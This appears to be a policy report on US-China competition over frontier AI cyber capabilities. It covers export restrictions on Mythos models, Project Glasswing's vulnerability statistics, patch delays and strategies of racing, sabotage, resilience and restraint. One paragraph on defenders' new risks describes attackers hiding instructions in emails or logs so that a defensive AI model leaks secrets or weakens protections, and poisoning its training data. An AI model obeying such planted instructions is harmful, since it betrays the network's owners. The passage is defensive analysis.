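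### What the order achieved

The order kept Fable 5 from everyone for about 19 days, so it could delay a rival that needed the model by at most that long. The real delay was probably shorter, because the model had already been on sale for three days and MiniMax had once switched to a new Claude model in less than a day. At 100 requests a day each, 24,000 false accounts could collect 16 million answers in a week. *Dependence Day?*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, reports that Fable 5 also limited itself automatically when it detected attempts to train a copy.

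Defenders lost time as well. More than 100 security researchers protested that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026). American organisations using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own systems had to stop for two weeks, and foreign ones for longer. If the rival gained nothing from Fable 5 in the meantime, the order shortened the defenders' lead.

The case for the order is that officials could not be sure on 12 June how serious the problem was. If Amazon's method had given anyone with a Fable 5 account all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, two weeks without either model would have been justified. But the government could have asked Anthropic to block the one method or suspend Fable 5 alone, and left Mythos 5 with partners it already trusted. The government did secure promises of earlier access to new models for testing and faster reports of misuse.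 These may matter more than the 19 days lost, though Anthropic had already worked with it on such tests for nearly two years.

### The CIA's briefings to American laboratories

Sharing intelligence with AI companies is another way to protect a lead. In December the *Washington Post* revealed that a new CIA unit has been giving American AI companies top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). One current and two former officials confirmed the programme. Some of them named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the newspaper couldn't confirm which companies took part or how detailed the briefings were.

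Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, says the briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies its spies want. A warning about what the spies want helps a laboratory protect its weights. Learning what has worked for Chinese researchers, or where they are stuck, could also help an American company choose its own research.

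The second use is much more controversial. American policy has long forbidden spying to give particular companies a commercial advantage. President Obama put the ban in writing in 2014, after failing to persuade China to stop stealing from American companies, and President Biden repeated it in 2022. The CIA would not say how the briefings fit with that policy. It may argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security, like the Soviet weapons designs it passed to American defence contractors during the Cold War. But AI companies also sell their products to the public, so the same information could help them commercially.

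China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned". In its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026), Mao Ning accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. China has its own record of industrial espionage, so it is not a neutral critic. But the report still makes it harder for Washington to persuade other countries that only China uses spies to help its AI companies.

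### How many months denial buys

Suppose a rival is five months behind and keeping pace. If denial removes a share s of its progress and the rival finds no substitute, then after T months its lag is

5 + sT.

| Share of the rival's progress removed | Lag after one year (months) | Lag after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 8 | 11 |
| 33% | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 11 | 17 |

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, among other pressures. If the lag grew from five months to nine, Chinese models would lose about a third of a year's progress. This is possible, but tests of hacking ability don't show it yet. The House committees, by contrast, concluded from Zhipu's model that nobody could still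 assume Chinese models were safely six months behind. But their example, a Chinese model that reached Mythos Preview's level five months later, suggests a lag only slightly shorter than six months.

Four extra months of lead would help most with work that takes a little longer than the present lead, such as repairing a large government network or moving the most sensitive systems to new encryption. They would help much less with slower work. For example, a water company that needs five years to replace its industrial equipment would get another 7 percent of it done.

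The formula leaves out what the rival does in response. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy American chips has more reason to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the money and experience to improve them. A customer abroad who can't rely on American models may pay a Chinese company instead. China could make the same mistake. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its own best models.

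Some of these measures have much greater drawbacks than others. Better protection of weights costs the developer money and is somewhat inconvenient, but it takes nothing from allies or defenders. Closing fraudulent accounts inconveniences a few honest customers. Chip controls reduce American companies' sales in China, but they also limit how many agents a rival can run, even if it already has a good model. A ban on all foreigners has the greatest drawback, because it shuts out the allies and defenders who would otherwise use the extra months to repair their own systems.

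## Defending at speed: Project Glasswing and the American government's own pace

A lead in AI protects a country only if its defenders repair their systems before the rival catches up. The largest public attempt at this is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected organisations early access to its Mythos models since April 2026. Seven months later, Anthropic's models had found about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and the company knew of 629 fixes.

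### Who took part

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic gave them free use of it and donated $4 million to open-source security groups, whose members would have to fix many of the flaws without pay.

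In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need tools like these, so the first 200 partners were a fraction of 1 percent of that number.

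Anthropic widened access later in the year. In August it added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it set up three levels of access that any qualified security team can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

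### What the models found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical severity, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

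The figures for open-source software are more complete, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that check | 5,087 | 13% |
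| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 | 1.7% |

The models were usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed by May that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were that severe.

Critics think the numbers make the project look more successful than it is. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed by May and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. In November the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed, a narrower measure than the 629. That was 15 more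 than in early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same eight weeks.

VulnCheck also traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two. That small share is reasonable evidence against the claim that Mythos has transformed the public record of flaws. The low number of flaws used in attacks is weak evidence of how dangerous they are, because Glasswing is meant to fix flaws before attackers find them, and few attackers had a comparable model before the autumn.

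### Checking reports and writing fixes

Before users are safe from a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a fix, and every owner of an affected machine has to install it.

The first delay is at Anthropic, which says it has held back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. By November its outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing.

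To get round this bottleneck, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October, a free service that sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who ask for them. By then, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), testers checked 97 serious findings in a trial of the scanner and found that 85 were good enough to disclose, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was wrong.

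Results in use have been less clear-cut. The maintainers of curl, the heavily checked data-transfer program, had published 34 of the scanner's reports by early November. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. Curl is a hard test because it may have few flaws left to find. But its maintainers still had to read all 34 reports, work that Anthropic's paid reviewers used to do. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with serious reports, which excludes the overworked projects that most need help.

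Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix. By then maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably covers only those 75. If the quick repairs came first, the average for all 530 will be much longer.

The November count suggests that it will. If all 629 fixes came after April, maintainers fixed about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws still open would take more than four years to fix. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the reports are probably only weeks old, some of the flaws are trivial, and Anthropic misses fixes that maintainers don't announce. Even so, several maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

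Companies that own their code are much better at fixing flaws than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own programs. Such companies employ the programmers, know what the code is for and can set their own priorities, while an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with one free evening a week.

### What automated repair can do

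The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix them without human help. Together the systems found 54 (77 percent) and fixed 43 (61 percent), up from 37 percent and 25 percent in the semi-final a year earlier.

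DARPA put the average time to submit a fix at 45 minutes and the average cost of a task at about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied fixes for 11 of them.

Even in 2025 a program could often write a fix in under an hour, and the models of late 2026 are far better programmers, so most of the two weeks in Anthropic's average must go on other work. A maintainer has to understand the proposed change, check that it removes the cause and not just one way of triggering it, and make sure it breaks nothing for users who rely on the old behaviour. Automated tests catch some of these problems, but many old projects have few tests. Planted flaws are also easier in one respect, because the organisers know what a correct repair looks like.

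AI can help with this too, for example by writing the missing tests. Anthropic now includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can. Releasing the fix, the last step, is harder to automate because the maintainer has to be willing to do it and is responsible for the result.

### A shorter deadline

Security researchers traditionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that others were unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that the company now sees them do so more often.

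VulnCheck's figures suggest the same. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Claude may have reported some flaws twice, or Anthropic may have updated its labels all at once. But VulnCheck had predicted such a rise because it expected others to find and fix many of the flaws while they waited in Anthropic's queue. The rise is some of the first large-scale evidence that separate searches now find the same flaws. Such overlap would also empty an intelligence agency's stock of zero-days.

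The value of a shorter window depends on how often outsiders rediscover flaws. At the 5.7 percent a year that RAND found in its older data, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within 90 days is 1.4 percent, so there is little reason to hurry. At 40 percent a year, the chance is 12 percent over 90 days and 4 percent over 30.

There is a gain only if the maintainer finishes the fix in time. Otherwise, publishing the flaw on day 30 reveals it to every attacker at once. A large company can assign more programmers to meet a deadline, but a volunteer may not be able to. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and to a sustainable pace for projects that face many reports. It has also given maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws already past the old deadline.

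### Getting fixes onto machines

Anthropic's count of 629 covers only fixes to the project's own code, and the company warns that users may not have installed them. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate a device uses to check that it is connected to a genuine bank or email provider. The library's makers have fixed it, but a company that built wolfSSL into a router or an electricity meter must now add the new version to its own software, test it and send it to customers, who must then install it. The flaw will remain in products whose maker has closed or no longer supports them.

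Nobody has published how long Glasswing's fixes take to reach users, but older data gives some idea. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of their networks, and that they took a median of 32 days to do so. During that time, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it.

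Hospitals are slower to install updates. The FBI noted in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, but its software may go out of support much sooner. A hospital can't take a scanner out of service whenever an update arrives, and it has to be sure the update won't affect patients. Utilities have similar problems with the controllers that run pumps and switches, which they may be able to stop only during planned maintenance.

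The record on weapons is also poor. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in weapons under development. In one case, only 1 of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test had been fixed. The audit is old, but many of the weapons will be in service for decades.

### The government's own pace

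In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies told organisations that they had months rather than years to prepare. The American government itself has trouble meeting that timetable.

CISA, which is responsible for securing civilian federal networks and advises utilities and hospitals, lost about 1,000 people in 2025, nearly a third of its staff. Smaller agencies and water companies with no security staff depend on it most. AI can make CISA's remaining employees more productive, but people still have to visit water companies and persuade their managers to act.

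Federal funding is also slow. An agency starts preparing its budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. An agency that responded to the Mythos announcement in April 2026 through the ordinary process would have requested money for the year starting in October 2027. By then, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro will have been public for 11 months. Agencies can move existing funds sooner, but only by taking them from other work. Hiring outside experts for classified work adds further delay because a new top-secret clearance often takes more than six months.

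The White House took about two months to produce a policy. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes officials who first signalled interest in clamping down on AI risks and then met resistance from figures aligned with Silicon Valley. An executive order followed on 2 June, calling for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before their release.

A thirty-day government review takes up about a fifth of a five-month lead. If the government uses that time only to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, most defenders start a month later and the rival's schedule doesn't change. Letting trusted defenders use the model during the review gives them a month's head start on everyone else. The review is therefore much more useful alongside a programme like Glasswing than as a replacement for one.

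### Two programmes for going faster

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models within a year, if it doesn't have them already. The Washington think tank wants every organisation to find and fix its worst flaws within months, then use AI to watch continuously for new ones. Rosen and Covino's memo in *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the weeks before the June order, puts more weight on the government's ability to see what is coming.

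| Task | CSIS | Rosen and Covino |
|---|---|---|
| Test new models | 30-day review before release, and a wider informal review afterwards | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, and tests of models that companies use only internally |
| Share warnings | The executive branch ranks flaws by urgency, and a new research centre collects data on breaches | The intelligence director's office becomes the central hub, with CAISI |
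| Repair systems | Federal money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities | CISA and the NSA use AI to attack and test federal networks, and energy department laboratories do the same kind of work for industrial controls |
| Find people | More public funding for academic and government experts | A reserve corps of experts who already have clearances |

The government has adopted parts of this. The June order includes the 30-day review, which CSIS supports, and begins to define the role of ranking flaws and sharing guidance. NIST is extending its security guidance to AI systems. The more expensive measures, such as CAISI's $84 million, the research centre and the money for utilities, depend on Congress.

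The $84 million would buy better warning. CAISI's tests show how long a lead is and when it is about to end, but they don't repair anything. Rosen and Covino's point about internal models is strong, though, because companies use their best models themselves before releasing them, and existing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. Earlier testing would give defenders more notice at little cost.

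The funding CSIS proposes for utilities and open-source projects would do more to shorten deployment time, because that is where repairs are delayed. The reserve corps would reduce the delay caused by security clearances. The government would clear experts before it needed them, and an expert who already has a clearance can start in days.

Both programmes also give CISA new duties. CSIS wants it to design the system for tracking breaches, and Rosen and Covino want it to help run the tests on federal networks. Unless it hires, the agency would take on this work with two-thirds of the staff it had in 2024. The case for hiring is stronger if Ferren, Segal and Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations are right that American threats and counterattacks have done little to restrain Chinese hackers, because the United States would then have to rely mainly on defence.

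### Cloud software, federal networks and industrial controls

Glasswing offers a rough test of whether a lead lasts long enough for defenders to fix software flaws. It began in April, and in November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 on two of AISI's simulated networks. In those seven months, about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported got a known fix. AISI did not test whether Kimi could find the same flaws in source code, so it may not be able to find all the rest.

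Systems vary widely around the average. The table assumes a five-month lead, about what Mythos 5 had over Kimi, and steady replacement of old equipment.

| System | Deployment time (months) | Protected when the rival catches up | Months of exposure after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software | 1 (assumed) | All | 0 |
| Federal computers with supported software | 3 (assumed) | All | 0 |
| Federal routers and firewalls that no longer get updates | 18 | 28% | 13 |
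| Industrial controls with a 20-year life | 240 | 2% | 235 |

Cloud software passes easily because the provider owns both the code and the machines, so it can fix a flaw once and protect millions of customers, often before they know about it. Most large providers were also among the first to get Mythos. A small business that moves its email to one of them benefits from that head start without doing any security work itself.

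Federal agencies can fix a flaw quickly when an order names it, but they take longer to replace old equipment. A 2021 CISA directive gave civilian agencies two weeks, in most cases, to fix a newly found flaw that attackers were already using. In February 2026, CISA gave agencies up to 18 months to remove routers, firewalls and similar devices that their makers no longer update. Volt Typhoon used devices of this kind to enter American networks. If agencies removed them at a steady pace over the full 18 months, fewer than a third would be gone after five months.

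Even a two-year lead would cover only a tenth of the time needed to replace industrial controls, so a utility has to protect the old equipment in place. It can remove unneeded remote connections, install gateways that let readings out but no commands in, and make sure that staff can still run the pumps by hand. If these measures took six months, the exposure would fall from nearly 20 years to one month. An intruder who got past the gateway or came in through a technician's laptop could still exploit the flaws, but fewer attackers could reach them.

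Searching for flaws once is not enough, because a later model will find some that Mythos missed. A cloud provider can repeat the work with every new model, but a utility can't replace its controllers every six months. Gateways and manual controls are a better use of the utility's money than fixing each flaw, because they work even against flaws nobody has found yet.

### New flaws and new dependence

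Defenders who rely on AI also take on new risks. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new flaws more than 10 percent of the time. If AI fixes 1,000 flaws and adds 100, the software is still much safer, and another round of scanning and fixing should leave about 10, provided the scanner detects the new flaws. A model that checks its own fix may miss its own mistake, so it is safer to have a different model or a person check it. Human programmers also introduce flaws when they repair code, so the fair comparison is between AI's error rate and theirs.

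An AI model that defends a network can also give attackers a way into it. An attacker may hide instructions in an email or log file that the model reads, tricking it into revealing secrets or weakening its protections. Or the attacker may tamper with the data from which the model learns what normal activity looks like. The more a model can do without human approval, the more harm these attacks can cause. An agency could, for example, let a model isolate a suspicious laptop by itself but require a person to approve any change to its main firewall rules.

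Programs often contain old features that few people use but any attacker can reach. Removing them or switching them off takes almost no new code and gets rid of the flaws inside, including those nobody has found. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a project in which Claude looked for features to remove or switch off in 25 open-source programs. It quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this approach "the one thing that reliably works." The drawback is that someone usually still uses the old feature.

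Dependence on a few companies is harder to fix. Anthropic alone decided which 200 organisations got Mythos first. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may divert money and attention from repairing weak infrastructure. The arrangement proved fragile in June, when American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks because of an export order concerning foreigners.

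But restricting the model for a few months also gave defenders a head start, since publishing it in April would have given every attacker the same tool at the same time. The two aims conflict less if defenders treat early access as temporary and use it to fix flaws. Those fixes remain if the company withdraws its model or raises the price, but a network that relies on the model to detect intruders immediately loses that protection. For constant monitoring, an agency therefore needs a second supplier or an open-weight model it can run on its own machines.

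## Race, deny, harden or agree: the dispute over strategy

On 20 November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he welcomed an agreement with Beijing to keep humans in charge of military AI. Governments often combine strategies like this, but writers on the subject usually prioritise one. Most favour one of four strategies: staying ahead at the frontier, threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, spreading AI and making society more resilient, or agreeing on limits with the rival.

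### Staying ahead

The country at the frontier learns first which new attacks are possible, so it has time to prepare. The encryption warnings of December are the best example so far. Anthropic's model had reportedly found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography by October, and the NSA told operators to change their encryption before anyone had reported an attack exploiting the weakness. If a Chinese laboratory had found it first and kept it secret, American operators might have learned of it only after an attack had done damage.

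Aschenbrenner adds that a lead gives a country time to make its own AI safe. *Situational Awareness* expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and quickly produce much better successors. The leader might then need to pause for six months to check that it could control them, or it might move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A country would have time for this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead.

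He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because both governments would know that falling months behind might mean staying behind for good, and either could break the treaty by racing ahead. Instead, he wants the United States, once it is clearly winning, to offer China a deal. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on spreading it.

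Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. President Trump has shown little interest in using it that way. When reporters asked about American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he said, "We're leading China in AI... and frankly I want to keep it that way," according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a country needs a lead before it can use one for safety.

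### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same fear but argues against a race. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others or, if it lost control, endanger them, so rivals have good reason to stop anyone who tries to build it alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

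Sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would watch for a bid for dominance, and hackers would secretly spoil the training of new models. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. To keep this stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody mistakes ordinary AI services for a bid for dominance. It also advises against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China might respond with sabotage or a programme of its own.

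This strategy is attractive largely because it requires no trust. Each side only has to believe that the other can and will interfere. Interference is feasible because a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. A training run that saves its progress every few hours loses at most a few hours of work when an attack stops it, so hackers would have to break in repeatedly or corrupt the model undetected. Defenders of the strategy can reply that repeated delays might make a bid pointless. But if hacking fails, the next step is a physical attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

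Whether a government would take that step depends on how sure it is. Let p be the chance that the rival's programme will lead to dominance, q the chance that an attack would stop it, and w the chance that the attack would start a major war. If the government thinks war and the rival's dominance are equally bad, attacking makes sense only if

pq > w.

If p is 10 percent and q is 50 percent, the government should accept at most a 5 percent risk of war. If p rises to 80 percent and q stays the same, it should accept up to 40 percent. The threat is therefore hard to believe early on, when there is still time for other measures, and believable only when a crisis is already very dangerous. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

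Low-effort sabotage also depends on each side's data centres staying easy to hack. If both countries use AI to repair their software, they will lose the covert options and only violent ones will remain.

### Adoption and resilience first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading important technologies throughout their economies, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States grew faster, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who spread machine tools from one industry to another. In the 1980s, Japan led in several electronics industries, but the United States made better use of computers across its economy. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than its research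 record suggests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods advance faster than people can build useful products with them, and that organisations change how they operate more slowly still. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Because nobody can predict which threats will appear, they favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the harm from many kinds of attack. They consider it fragile to rely on keeping AI from bad actors, since one leak or one careless developer can defeat the effort.

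Kahl and Mitre apply similar reasoning to China. They count five races, including military adoption of AI, its spread through the economy and the contest to supply other countries with AI. They think the United States has a narrow lead at the frontier but is less secure in the other races. China can move commercial technology into its military more easily, and it installs more industrial robots than any other country. American security agencies buy slowly and don't get the newest models early enough.

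One objection to this school is that attackers can adopt AI much faster than whole economies. The number of control panels for the attack program ARTEX, for example, grew about tenfold in the seven weeks after its developer withdrew it. But the attacks of that autumn mostly used known weaknesses, so ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. The encryption flaw is a stronger objection because ordinary care would not have revealed it, although an organisation able to change its algorithms quickly would suffer less.

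### Mutual restraint

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has three dangers. The United States could lose. The race could also start a war, because AI is hard to count or measure and both sides might think they would win. Worst of all, either side could build something that neither can control.

They also doubt that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they think American companies have helped promote the idea of a race because they gain from it. Washington itself has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. But if Americans behave as though there is a race, Beijing may feel forced to join one.

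Supporters of agreement favour bringing Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety, doing joint research on alignment, and publishing whatever works. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. Likewise, neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of superintelligence.

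Much of Rendall and colleagues' evidence on China concerns its public actions, and China might look the same from outside if it had a secret programme. Aschenbrenner also expects Beijing to mobilise once it sees what AI can do. Rendall and colleagues give a good partial reply when they argue that publishing safety research helps even if China does race. But publishing it does little to protect a water company from hackers who use existing models.

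### How American AI looks from Beijing

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Searching for software flaws is especially likely to cause one, because the same search can find flaws to repair at home and to exploit abroad. When the NSA tests Mythos on American networks, China can't tell whether the agency intends to repair the flaws it finds or exploit them, and the agency has reportedly used the model for both.

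In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, published a warning in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, combine them into attacks and complete complex hacking tasks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

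This is very close to what the Five Eyes agencies said in June about their own networks. But hacking was only one of the six risks Chen listed. He put political security first, and complained that hostile forces were using AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He also listed American technology controls, which Washington presents as a defence against Chinese AI.

Chen did not mention Chinese hacking, which gives Americans their own reasons to be afraid. Martin notes that leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Anthropic had also just described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates, that used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Martin mentions no attack that used those flaws.

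Chen's fears have some basis. That month a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of China uses for messages and payments. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that both powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks, but that China worried about others using "security" as an excuse to restrict its development. Beijing may therefore see an American proposal for joint safety limits as another export control.

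### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sources disagree about whether the Trump administration and China discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. A photo caption in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says the two governments agreed there to hold new talks, while *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says AI was absent from the summit.

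China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November" and the Chinese government said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

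The channel had no agreed rules at that point. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that the American trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides should use the November round to agree which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report.

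Bessent described similar aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither Xinhua's report nor the account of Bessent's interview mentions an agreed definition of an incident.

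The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

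Even talks that produce no treaty can be useful. Former officials told Chow that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes informal meetings between experts from both countries at universities and think tanks, where they can discuss ideas that neither government is ready to propose.

### Does a lead turn into defence?

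The four strategies rest on different answers to this question and three others.

| Strategy | Does a lead turn into defence? | Is a decisive advantage possible? | Can states verify agreements? | Does haste make AI less safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead | Yes, through early warning | Yes | Not well enough | Yes, so a long lead is vital |
| Threaten sabotage | Not if rivals disable the leader | Yes, so rivals must prevent it | In part, with threats as a backstop | Yes |
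| Adopt and harden | Only if people install the defences | Unlikely | Resilience matters more | Less than others fear |
| Restrain both sides | Not reliably | Perhaps, but nobody knows for whom | Hard for limits, easier for shared research | Yes, and this is the gravest danger |

A follower benefits from some of the leader's defensive work. Chinese users get the same software fixes as American ones, and anyone can read the NSA's advice on encryption. This weakens the case for being first. Supporters of racing can reply that the leader decides what to publish, so a country that relies on its rival's warnings has no protection against the flaws the rival keeps secret.

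Frontier research and repair also compete for chips and good security engineers. Chips used to train the next model aren't available to search existing software for flaws. Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so the next dollar would probably buy more protection if it went to repairs. But a country that stopped frontier research altogether would eventually not know what to repair.

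### Is a decisive advantage possible?

Amadori and colleagues explain how a small lead might become permanent. If AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI improves fastest, so the gap keeps growing.

A lead could become much more valuable without getting longer. Suppose a rival stays five months behind while AI makes research ten times faster in both countries. Those five months would then contain as much progress as fifty did before. A water company that needs sixty months to replace its equipment would still need sixty, unless AI also sped up manufacturing and installation. Faster research could therefore help attackers more than defenders.

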